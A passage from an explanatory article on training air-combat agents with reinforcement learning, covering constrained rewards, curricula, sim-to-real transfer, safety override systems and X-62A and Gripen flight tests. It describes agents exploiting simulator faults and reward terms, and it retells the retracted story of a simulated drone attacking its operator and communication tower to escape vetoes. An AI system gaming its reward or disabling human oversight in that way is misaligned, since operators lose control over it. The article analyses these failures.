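Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected cost and d is the limit. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, then $J_C$ is the crash rate, leaving aside discounting. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[J_C - d]\big)$$

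The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit is 1% and η is 1,000. If the agent crashes in 5% of its fights, λ rises by 40 points, and if the rate later falls to 0.5%, λ drops by 5. λ acts as a crash penalty that adjusts itself, so the designer doesn't have to recalculate it whenever γ or another reward term changes.

The multiplier can also help detect exploits. According to the survey, a high final λ means the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce the cost. In a dogfight, that would suggest the rest of the reward is pushing the agent towards crashing.

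No published air combat study appears to have tested this method. The closest applications are in other kinds of flight. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) uses it for a drone that must keep its distance from obstacles. The multiplier rises when violations are frequent and falls as the policy becomes safer. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compares Lagrangian methods with other ways to keep a controller within limits.

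*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that with this method, policies often break the limit during training because the multiplier may still be too low. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) shows that the method can also overshoot, with the cost and the multiplier rising and falling a quarter of a cycle apart. The paper damps these swings with an update rule from control engineering.

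Rare events make the updates noisy. An agent that crashes in 1% of fights will have no crashes in about 37% of batches of 100 fights, and λ will fall after those batches even though the agent is no safer. The limit also applies to an average, so it permits an occasional crash.

A command filter works on each action instead. Greco's filter lowers the nose and adds power near a stall, rolls the wings back towards level when the bank is too steep, and limits how far each control can move per step. It prevents many crashes in training but can also prevent good flying. A level 9 g turn needs a bank of about 84°, so a much lower bank limit would rule out the hardest turns. An agent trained with the filter may also come to depend on it and then need it whenever it flies.

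### Easier tasks first

A curriculum changes the order of the tasks instead of the reward. In APL's version, the software moved the task one stage closer to the real game each time the agent reached a set win ratio. Aurora's example of an air combat curriculum has five stages:

| Stage | Starting position |
|---|---|
| Very easy | Directly behind the opponent |
| Easy | Another attacking position |
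| Medium | Neutral |
| Hard | Defensive |
| Very hard | Directly in front of the opponent |

APL saw a curriculum as a way to avoid reward shaping, but Hussain and colleagues say a curriculum takes more reward tuning than training on the final task from the start. Aurora's third place doesn't settle the question, because the company also used handmade rewards, imitation, self-play and a hierarchy of policies, and Hussain and colleagues don't report separate results for each.

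Jung and colleagues combine a curriculum with reward shaping in their F-16 study. Training begins with unarmed pursuit and ends with fights from neutral positions. Their best agent destroyed its opponent in 94.8% of easy tests, 90.8% of medium ones and 76.8% of hard ones, in which the opponent used weapons and countermeasures. They did not train the same agent without the curriculum, so its contribution is unknown.

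As a side effect, an agent may fly well only from the positions it practised. Lockheed Martin's aggressive shooter, which trained from a narrow range of starting positions, did better than the control-zone policy from attacking positions but worse from neutral ones.

### Copying an expert

Imitation gives an agent examples of the behaviour the designers want, so it doesn't have to find a rare reward by chance. Li, Zuo and colleagues recorded 20 successful fights by a rule-based script, about 30,000 pairs of situations and actions. They then trained their agent to minimise

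$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\lambda\,L_{\text{copy}}$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the agent's expected return rises, and $L_{\text{copy}}$ measures how far the agent's actions are from the script's. The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale, and λ, which is not the Lagrange multiplier here, sets how strongly the agent copies the script. In the adaptive version, the agent copies the script only where it estimates that the script's action is better than its own.

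| Opponent | Imitation only | Learning only (TD3) | Both, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Weaving | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Circling | 65% | 0% | 96.5% |

The combined method builds on TD3, so the comparison is good evidence that imitation helped. Imitation alone did worse against the manoeuvring opponents because small errors took the agent into situations the recordings didn't cover.

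Copying for too long can hold an agent back. In a second version, λ started at 0.5 and fell steadily to zero over 2,500 rounds. That agent learned faster at first but was less stable later, which Li, Zuo and colleagues attribute to overfitting the script. Imitation doesn't remove exploits, since their trained agents still learned to ram. An agent can also learn an exploit from the expert if the script or pilot has adapted to a fault in the simulator.

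Sun and Tan's simulator returns the action its own rule-based pilot would have taken at each step, which makes imitation training easy to set up. Aurora started its learning agent with imitation, then trained it against the company's earlier rule-based agents.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Designers can also fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of flights. The usual model gives the probability that a judge prefers flight A to flight B as

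$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)/\beta}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards the model assigns to the two flights, and β describes how inconsistent the judge is. When A's total exceeds B's by β, the judge picks A about 73% of the time. The algorithm adjusts the reward until it predicts the recorded choices well, then trains an agent on that reward.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this to simulated fast jets, but a program made the choices instead of pilots. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes the same kind of task, in which one jet manoeuvres relative to another, for instance to join it in formation. The learned reward can use 30 measurements of the flight, and the simulator is not presented as realistic. Both studies use decision trees for the reward, so a person can read the learned rules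 much more easily than with a neural network.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that handmade rewards for small-drone aerobatics agreed with human judgements only 60.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their preference-based method reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained on a shaped reward, compared with 55.2% for an earlier one. If that performance was scored with a handmade reward, the score may understate how well judges thought the drone flew.

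In air combat, the main side effect of fitting a reward to pilots' comparisons would probably be conservatism. Pilots who disapprove of head-on gun attacks would teach the agent to avoid them, whether or not the attacks win. The fitted reward can also be inaccurate for flights unlike any the pilots have compared. An agent searching for high reward may find those flights, so researchers have to keep collecting comparisons as it improves.

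### Diagnosing a rising return and falling wins

Suppose an agent makes ten decisions per second with a discount factor γ of 0.99. It earns up to 1 point per step for a good position behind its opponent and 50 for a kill. It loses 50 if the opponent shoots it down and a few points for flying too low. The designers save one copy of the agent halfway through training and another at the end, then run 200 test fights with each.

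| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Position points per fight | 310 | 920 |
| Low-altitude penalty | −8 | −5 |
| Kills and losses | 20 | 13 |
| **Average logged return** | **322** | **928** |
| Wins | 124 | 82 |
| Draws at the time limit | 30 | 88 |
| Losses | 46 | 30 |

The return has almost tripled, while the win rate has fallen from 62% to 41%. The designers can look for the cause in this order:

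1. **Check that the fall is real.** The difference is 21 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both copies must face the same opponents from the same starts, with the random exploration used in training switched off.
2. **Compare results by opponent.** If wins fell against only one or two opponents, the agent has probably forgotten how to beat them and needs more fights against them. Suppose here that they fell against all of them.
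3. **Find the reward term that rose.** Position points went up by 610 and the total by 606, so the position term explains the whole increase.
4. **Count the endings.** Draws nearly tripled and losses fell. The agent isn't crashing or getting shot down more often, but it is failing to finish its fights.
5. **Watch the draws.** A timid agent would stay far away, while one that is collecting position points would sit behind its opponent without shooting. Suppose the playbacks show the second pattern.
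6. **Work out the incentive.** As in the earlier tracking example, endless pursuit is worth more than a kill (100 points against 50), so the agent is right to hold its fire. If the kill had been worth more, the designers would next check whether the simulator was registering hits properly and whether training had become unstable.
7. **Change one thing and repeat the tests.** The designers could raise the kill reward to 150 or make the position term potential-based, then retrain with several random seeds. If they choose the larger kill reward, they also need to count fights in which both aircraft are destroyed, because the agent would now gain 150 points and lose only 50 in each one.

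## From simulator to real aircraft

Flying a policy on a real aircraft can reveal simulator errors that further simulated tests would miss, at least in the parts of the fight that are not simulated. Researchers call the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on an aircraft the *transfer gap*.

Learned policies have flown a full-size fighter since December 2022, but the military programmes publish little about what went wrong. The most candid account is *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026), which describes a policy trained to steer a 2.9 kg fixed-wing drone into another one using a nose-mounted camera. The policy set the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder with no autopilot in between.

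### What changes in flight

In most simulators, a policy receives the exact state of the fight and its command takes effect at the next step, but an aircraft's sensors report that state with errors and a delay. In early flights, the drone's software supplied data 10 to 20 times per second to a policy trained with 40 to 50 updates per second. At 10 updates per second, the latest data can be a tenth of a second old, which is enough to spoil a gun's aim.

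Delay can also make an aircraft oscillate, because the policy keeps correcting an error that has already gone. A simple model shows how. Suppose a controller reduces an aiming error θ at a rate proportional to its size, but measures it τ seconds late:

$$\dot\theta(t) = -K\,\theta(t-\tau)$$

The error dies away smoothly if Kτ is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it oscillates with shrinking amplitude, and above 1.57 the oscillations grow. With K at 16 per second, the aircraft settles smoothly when the delay is 0.02 seconds (Kτ = 0.32), but the same controller is unstable when the delay is 0.1 seconds (Kτ = 1.6).

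Actuators add to the delay. In their simulator, van Hamersveld and colleagues gave the control surfaces a time constant of 0.05 seconds and the throttle one of 0.4 seconds. In 0.02 seconds, a surface therefore completes about a third of a commanded change and the throttle about 5%. A policy trained without these lags would have learned to act as if the whole change happened at once.

The airframe also differs from its model. The team estimated the drone's aerodynamics from three flights, and even between the two best, one estimate of how strongly the elevator pitches the aircraft was 25% higher than the other. Wind was less of a problem, perhaps because the policy had trained with it. In simulated tests, winds of up to 9 m/s barely changed the policy's results.

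Unfamiliar opponents hurt the policy's performance more. It had trained mainly by chasing targets from behind, and in simulation it intercepted 83% of those. It intercepted only 47% at an approach angle of 45° and 58% head-on. Against targets flying at 20 m/s, partly outside its training range, it intercepted 70%, while a conventional controller that pointed at the target intercepted 92%.

Flights also don't start and stop like training episodes. The policy's inputs initially included the time since the engagement began. In flight, the software ran continuously while a person switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the elapsed time grew far beyond any value in training. The policy behaved unpredictably, and the team removed the input. In training, the episode ended at interception, but in flight the drone passed through its virtual target and then turned violently to find it again.

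| Target in flight tests | Attempts | Interceptions | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | The drone turned away once, about 70 m from the target |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | Two near misses and two aborted attempts |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 | On one attempt the drone chased something else in the sky |

Software drew the virtual targets into the camera's view, which separated control from vision. The team blames the two aborted attempts on position estimates far outside the training range. The real interceptions are less certain than they appear in the table. Both pilots took over to avoid a collision, and the closest distances estimated from camera images were roughly 3, 6 and 8 m, although the drone probably came closer in the last two cases. The threshold for intercepting the moving virtual target was 3 m.

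### How an exploit fails differently

Suppose two policies each win 80% of their simulated fights. The first uses sound tactics but trained with drag figures that were slightly too low. On a real aircraft it would be a little slow in every fight, and its win rate might fall to 75%. The second policy tries to win half its fights by stopping abruptly at an angle of attack where the simulator's drag table is wrong. If that manoeuvre always fails on a real aircraft, the policy loses all of those fights and wins 80% of the others, so its overall win rate falls to 40%.

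The exploiting policy's failures also cluster around one manoeuvre. Researchers can look for the same pattern in simulation by changing one suspect quantity in small steps. An imprecise policy usually gets worse gradually, while one that relies on an exploit may fail as soon as the simulator fault disappears.

But a collapse in performance doesn't prove that a policy exploited the simulator. The delay equation has a sharp threshold even without an exploit, and Sun and Tan's F-16 policy failed completely in the F-22 because the controller settings were wrong. A better test is to correct the suspected simulator fault and retrain the policy. If the policy was only imprecise, it should recover most of its score with the same tactics, whereas one that depended on the fault will have to find other tactics and may never score as well.

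The direction of a simulator error also matters. After their flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues found that they had mixed up two coordinate frames in their training simulator, which made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy could not exploit this error to turn better than a real aircraft, and it still intercepted targets in flight. When the team corrected the simulator, the policy's simulated performance fell slightly, so it had adapted to the error. An error that made turning twice as easy would have been more dangerous, because the policy could have learned to start its turns too late.

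The drone's rudder shows why odd behaviour is hard to classify. The policy swung the rudder rapidly from side to side in both simulation and flight. The swings grew almost in proportion to the policy's estimate of the target's distance, even when the researchers fed it false distances. They tested whether the motion helped it judge range, find a lost target or slow down, but found no support for any of these explanations. Replacing the policy's rudder commands with a conventional damper did not significantly reduce interceptions. The researchers suspect that the swinging earned some reward, but could not confirm it.

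The reward penalised abrupt commands only weakly. Before weighting, fully reversing the rudder in one step added 0.25 to the penalty, while progress towards the target could add up to 1 per step to the reward.

Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, also penalise changes between successive commands to prevent oscillation. At Turkish Aerospace, they trained policies to fly loops, barrel rolls and Immelmann turns (a half-loop followed by a half-roll) in simulated F-16 and Hurjet aircraft. Test pilots flew the reference manoeuvres in a simulator and helped evaluate the results. The paper concludes that the policies matched a professional pilot's quality, but it gives no pilot ratings. Policies that followed mathematically drawn paths flew more smoothly than those that copied pilots, but seemed less human. Barrel rolls became distorted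 when they began at an altitude the policy had not trained at. The study provides evidence about flying style, but it did not test transfer because none of the policies flew a real aircraft.

### Training for an uncertain aircraft

*System identification* narrows the gap by measuring the real aircraft. A pilot moves each control in turn, instruments record the response, and engineers fit the simulator's coefficients to the recordings. *Domain randomisation* accepts that some error will remain and varies the simulated aircraft between training episodes. The policy then maximises its average return over many versions of the aircraft:

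$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

Here ξ is one set of simulator properties, such as mass, lift and delay, and p is the distribution the software draws them from. In the drone study, the variation increased from zero to ±30% of the measured values as training went on.

Randomisation works only if the range includes the real aircraft's values. On the first identification flight, the team used the flight controller's estimate of the angle of attack and calculated that the lift coefficient rose by 1.34 per radian. The next two flights used a vane that measured the angle directly, and gave 3.11 and 2.85. A 30% range around 1.34 would have stopped at about 1.74, far below both of the more accurate figures.

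Randomisation can also remove the incentive to use an exploit. Suppose a tactic gains 100 points when a simulator fault is present and loses 20 when it isn't. The tactic raises the average score only if the fault appears in more than one episode in six. But designers randomise only the quantities they think of. The coordinate error was present in every version of the drone's simulator, however much the aircraft's coefficients varied. Varying lift and drag would likewise not correct a simulated gun that never misses.

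A policy that must fly many different aircraft performs less well, because it can't take full advantage of any one of them. Van Hamersveld and colleagues took their 30% figure from other work and say they don't know whether they needed so much.

Flight data can also improve the simulator. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a quadcopter that chased a simulated target around an 8 by 8 m indoor arena, using a policy trained in simulation and not retrained afterwards. At each step, the researchers compared the drone's next recorded state with the one their simulator predicted for the same command. This measures the simulator's error directly, without waiting for the policy to fail, but it covers only the manoeuvres flown, and small errors at each step can build up over a fight.

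### A conventional controller underneath

A policy that directly moves the control surfaces depends on the simulator for every detail of the aircraft's response. A conventional inner-loop controller reduces this dependence. The policy outputs a target roll rate or g-load, and the controller measures the aircraft's motion and adjusts the surfaces until it is close to the target.

With a simple proportional controller, the aircraft achieves a fraction L/(1 + L) of what the policy requests, where L is the strength of the feedback. If L is 10, that fraction is 91%. If the elevator is 20% less effective than expected, L falls to 8 and the fraction to 89%. The aircraft's response to the policy therefore changes by about 2%, instead of the 20% it would change without feedback.

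The F-16 needs a computer to stabilise it because the airframe doesn't return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, as Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*. In DARPA's live flights, the agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, and this computer moved the control surfaces. Search thinks direct control of the surfaces is unlikely to succeed in such an aircraft. The drone's success doesn't contradict this, because the drone's measured coefficients show that it is naturally stable in pitch.

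An inner loop doesn't correct poor tactics, and it introduces its own limits and delays. The simulator has to include those too.

### Systems that override the policy

An *automatic ground-collision avoidance system* monitors the terrain and the aircraft's predicted path. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air forces developed it for human pilots, who can lose consciousness in hard turns, but it works the same way when software is flying. Systems like this, which supervise another controller and intervene near a limit, are called *run-time assurance*.

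Abrupt intervention can spoil a manoeuvre that was still safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system that they tested on VISTA, the US Air Force's modified F-16, now designated the X-62A. The system continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180°. It finds the smallest safety margin h along that path and mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

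$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}$$

The constant β sets how early the system steps in. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would supply less than 1% of the command with 500 ft to spare, 37% with 100 ft and all of it at the limit.

Singletary and colleagues completed 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to break through a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft, and the safety system kept the aircraft between them. In another test, the system limited commands to between 0.2 and 4 g. The simplified flight model predicted no overshoot, but the aircraft exceeded the limits by a fraction of a g because its actuators lagged. Safety systems are therefore also subject to a gap between the model and the real aircraft, and need a margin for it. A human flew all 14 tests, so they don't show how the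 system would work with a learned policy that pushes against its limits in ways a pilot might not.

The X-62A's AI flights relied on an older system of "safety trips". The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said the moments after a trip can be disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially". The trips let the school treat a flight by an unproven agent as no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

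### The Air Combat Evolution programme

DARPA began Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019, with the AlphaDogfight Trials as its opening stage. Johns Hopkins APL set out the next steps in 2021. That February, teams fought simulated battles that put two F-16s against one and used missiles as well as guns. DARPA planned live dogfights between small aircraft later in the year, followed by flights in full-size L-39 jet trainers in late 2023 and 2024. To study pilots' trust in the AI, test pilots rode in the back of an L-29 jet while another pilot played the part of the AI.

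DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme skipped its planned small-aircraft phase and went straight to the X-62A, saving a year or more. APL did, however, put algorithms on its own small aircraft to reduce the risk of later flights. Agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL first flew the X-62A in December 2022.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and its own programme on combat beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated. The agents stayed inside real airspace boundaries, and engineers could revise an agent and fly it again within hours. Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE for DARPA, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he didn't specify.

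The first dogfight against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the official totals as 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights did not all test the same version of the agent.

The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. Safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time, but Kohler says they never had to during the dogfights. His statement doesn't cover the automatic safety trips, and nobody appears to have published how often the agents set those off.

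Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the clearest account of the rules and the problems. Fights had to stop if an aircraft went below 10,000 ft or came within 1,000 ft of another. Before flying a real aircraft, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of fights from an attacking position and to die in fewer than 10% from a defensive one. The company also checked how smoothly the agent flew. These tests would catch a weak agent, but an agent that exploited the simulator could pass the kill-rate test more easily than one that didn't.

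In early flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to range. Engineers built that limit into training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. Shield AI now includes Heron Systems, whose agent won AlphaDogfight by flying straight at its opponents, so the problem may have come from a similar style of attack. It could also have come from differences between the simulated and real aircraft, which the company says did not match exactly.

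The live fights could not show whether Heron's attack would work outside the simulator. Under the AlphaDogfight damage formula, an agent that turns away at 2,000 ft does only 16% of the damage of a full head-on pass, and even one that turns away at the 1,000 ft limit does only 64%. The altitude rule also kept the agents well away from the ground, where an incentive to crash would have the most effect.

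Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024. In Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*, he describes "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. He saw three versions of the software in about a dozen situations and thought the technology was "not quite ready yet". His assessment is an informed impression rather than a win rate. FlightGlobal describes the flight as a series of test points that made up parts of a dogfight.

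Even a published score would have to come from many fights to be reliable. If an agent won 90% of its simulated fights and was just as good in a real aircraft, it would still win seven or fewer of ten real fights about 7% of the time by chance. To measure the transfer gap, the teams would have to fly an unchanged agent repeatedly from the same starting positions in the simulator and the real aircraft.

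### Flight tests in 2025 and 2026

A flight test can expose errors only in the parts of the fight that are no longer simulated.

| Flights | Task | Opponent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Dogfights and long-range combat | Simulated | Unspecified differences from simulation |
| X-62A, 2023 | Dogfights with simulated weapons | Crewed F-16 | Distances and speeds, but no win rate |
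| Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Long-range combat | Crewed Gripen | Flights completed |
| X-62A, autumn 2025 | Missile evasion | Simulated missiles | Mostly expected manoeuvres, but no evasion rate |
| Gripen E, announced November 2026 | Long-range combat | Not stated | Flights completed |

These flights are good evidence that policies trained in simulation can control a real fighter through hard manoeuvres, but much weaker evidence about weapons and tactics. If an agent had learned to exploit the simulated gun or missile, it could keep doing so in a real aircraft, because the same kind of model would still determine who was hit.

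The 2025 missile-evasion project, Have Remy, shows the difficulty of moving agents from simulators to real aircraft. The magazine Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best ones to more detailed simulators. At least five flew on the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that real flight would be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations" used in training.

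The agents mostly rolled, pulled and weaved as pilots expected. But one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, lifting the crew out of their seats with negative g, and then dived. Pilots wouldn't normally do this, but it isn't necessarily an exploit, because training without a penalty for discomfort doesn't discourage negative g. Researchers would have to test the manoeuvre against a missile with different guidance to find out whether it exploited the missile model.

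Participants said the method worked, judging the project by whether the agents flew as they had in simulation rather than by how many missiles they evaded. Lockheed Martin also adjusted its simulations to match the aircraft's behaviour in flight. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), engineers could develop and test an update within hours.

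In Sweden, Saab and the defence company Helsing flew Helsing's Centaur agent on a production Gripen E fighter. *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Centaur learned by self-play. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a safety pilot aboard, it manoeuvred against a crewed Gripen and issued commands to fire. These flights were a harder test of perception than the ACE fights because Centaur used data from its own aircraft's sensors. In the ACE fights, according to Search, the agent received the opposing aircraft's data directly.

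Saab has since flown its own agent, and RBC-Ukraine's *Saab протестувала власні ШІ-агенти в керуванні винищувачем Gripen E* dates the announcement to 3 November 2026. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the agent controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios after training in simulation. Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. The company has not published a win rate, reward function or list of failures that would let outsiders judge whether the technology is ready.

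American work is also moving towards real sensors. The Air Force has ordered a radar for the X-62A, and its VENOM programme plans to use operational F-16s as test aircraft, with agents that rely on the jets' own sensors. DARPA's follow-on to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, aims to handle fights between several aircraft when information is incomplete. Participants in Have Remy expect their training and evaluation methods to carry over to that programme.

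The Air Force wants more than a thousand uncrewed *collaborative combat aircraft* to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Search, an Air Force test pilot, argues that the X-62A is too slow and expensive a way to get there, because each set of flights requires months of planning and involves dozens of organisations. The new aircraft will also face jamming, false radar warnings and opponents that don't share their positions. Flight results for learned policies under those conditions are hard to find, and Pierron and Lahire list transfer to real aircraft among the field's persistent challenges.

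## Costs that a mission reward leaves out

A policy that flies a real aircraft exactly as it flew in simulation can still waste fuel or fail to turn back when ordered, if its reward did not include fuel use or compliance with orders. Training favours any tactic that raises the expected return even slightly, however much it worsens something the reward omits.

Suppose designers care about both winning and saving fuel, but reward only winning. One tactic wins 80.0% of fights and burns 1,000 kg of fuel in each. Another wins 80.1% and burns 3,000 kg. The second has the higher return, even though it burns an extra 2,000 tonnes of fuel for each additional win. A real training run might not detect so small a difference in wins, in which case the choice between the tactics would be arbitrary and still wouldn't depend on fuel.

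Training sometimes reduces a cost that the reward leaves out, such as fuel use. Discounting favours quick kills, and short fights use less fuel. But training can also increase fuel use if the simulated aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, because burning fuel then makes the aircraft more agile.

### What four published rewards count

Källström, Granlund and Heintz (2022), in *Design of simulation-based pilot training systems using machine learning agents*, trained three aircraft to escort intruders out of protected airspace by flying within 5 km of each one. The aircraft shared a single reward, minus the sum of the distances from each intruder to its nearest defender. The table shows whether that reward and three earlier ones include costs that matter on a real mission.

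| Cost | PHANG-MAN, control-zone policy | Li and colleagues, missile combat | Selmonaj's group, two-dimensional escape policy | Källström and colleagues, air policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | No, though the agent observes it | No | No | No |
| Wear from hard manoeuvres | No | No | No | No |
| Collision risk | Partly, at some angles | No | No | No |
| Harm to friendly forces | No | Only through the final result | 2 points for destroying a friendly aircraft | No |
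| Airspace limits | Minimum altitude only | No | 5 points for hitting the edge of the map | No |
| Rules of engagement | No | No | No | No |
| Human orders | No | No | No | No |

An omission isn't always a fault. PHANG-MAN fought alone for at most five minutes, so it had no wingman to hit and little reason to save fuel. The omission matters when someone reuses the policy or its reward on a mission with wingmen and a flight home. Some newer rewards include a few of the missing penalties. Liu and colleagues penalise leaving the combat area, and Jung and colleagues penalise each missile and countermeasure used.

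PHANG-MAN's observations included nothing about instructions from a commander. A penalty for disobedience would therefore have been useless unless the policy also received its orders as an input.

In the air policing study, the reward did not count the cost of turning, and the agents turned frequently. Once per second, each agent chose to fly straight or to turn at between 2 and 4 g. After 90,000 training episodes, the researchers replaced one of the three agents with a human. Three simulator engineers filled this role, flying five runs each. Teams of agents and mixed teams both succeeded in 80% of runs, but the humans flew straight more often than the agents did.

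Källström and colleagues attribute the agents' constant hard turning partly to the low-level controls and partly to the reward, which gave the agents no incentive to avoid aggressive manoeuvres. The controls offered no gentle turns, since even a level 2 g turn needs 60° of bank. On a real aircraft, constant hard turning would burn fuel and fatigue the airframe. The turning apparently earned the agents no reward, so it wasn't an exploit, but the success rate didn't reveal it.

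The same researchers interviewed three experienced pilots and surveyed 25, from the Swedish Air Force and Saab. In the interviews, pilots said a synthetic pilot should weigh an enemy's value and threat before attacking, to avoid wasting fuel and missiles or taking needless risks. They also wanted it to make mistakes that trainees could learn to take advantage of. A reward for winning leaves out the trainee's learning, so an agent may become worse at training pilots as it gets better at winning.

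### The drone that killed its operator

The best-known story about an omitted cost describes a simulated drone test that never happened. It comes from *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), the Royal Aeronautical Society's report of a May 2023 event in London where Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke. Willison (2023) preserves the passage about his talk. In it, a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each attack. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, and the drone attacked the operator because "no-go" decisions kept it from doing so.

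Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying that the trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, and that it responded by destroying the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

The Society added a correction to its report on 2 June. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes the correction, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the outcome was plausible even without running it. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces more of the correction, including his statement that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

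The Air Force also denied the story, saying the remarks had been "taken out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*. That explanation fits the record less well than Hamilton's, because DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* quotes him as telling the audience "We were training it in simulation", which would sound like a real test in any context.

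As a thought experiment, the story illustrates a problem with penalties. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of 20 missile sites it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on six of them. The drone earns 140 points if it obeys and 200 if it kills the operator and destroys every site. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the 200 to 100, so obeying becomes the better option. But the drone can still gain the extra 60 points by destroying the communications tower, and if that is penalized too, by disabling its own radio. Each penalty blocks one way of getting the 60 points, but the drone is still rewarded for destroying the forbidden sites.

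A better fix is to award points for a site only if the operator has approved the attack. Killing or silencing the operator would then stop the drone from scoring. The story depends on a strange rule that lets the drone fire if it receives no response.

The story isn't evidence that any policy behaves this way, because it involved no simulator, reward or trained drone. A policy could learn the behaviour only in a simulator where the drone could hit an operator or tower and doing so stopped the vetoes. The drone would also have to happen to try the attack during training. Hamilton's view that the outcome is plausible is an expert's opinion about a hypothetical case, and is much weaker support than the constant turning measured in the air policing study.

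### Giving each objective a weight

If designers know about a cost, they can put it in the reward with an explicit weight. Källström and Heintz, in *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a strike aircraft that had to reach a target protected by air defences. An escort carried a jammer, which could hide both aircraft from the defending radar if the escort lined up behind the strike aircraft. Lining up took time, so the two aircraft had to trade speed against safety. At each one-second step, the reward was

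$$r = \theta\, r_{\text{time}} + (1-\theta)\, r_{\text{safe}} + r_{\text{target}}$$

The time term is −1 per step. The safety term penalises the escort's distance from a point 5 km behind the strike aircraft and rewards pointing the jammer along the line to the target. The last term is a shaping reward equal to the reduction in distance to the target.

The weight θ sets how much time counts relative to safety. One point of time counts as much as a quarter of a point of safety at θ = 0.2, and as much as four points at θ = 0.8. The researchers drew a new θ between 0.2 and 0.8 before each training episode and included it in the observations. A single policy therefore learned a range of trade-offs, and an instructor could choose among them after training.

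One pair of aircraft was trained with MADDPG, an algorithm that uses both aircraft's observations and actions to guide learning, and another with DDPG, which treats each aircraft separately. The results come from 1,000 simulations, averaged over five training runs. The published time scores evidently sum the two aircraft's times, because episodes were capped at 300 seconds, so the times below are half those scores.

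| θ | Safety score, MADDPG | Time, MADDPG | Safety score, DDPG | Time, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −358 | 198 s | −507 | 173 s |
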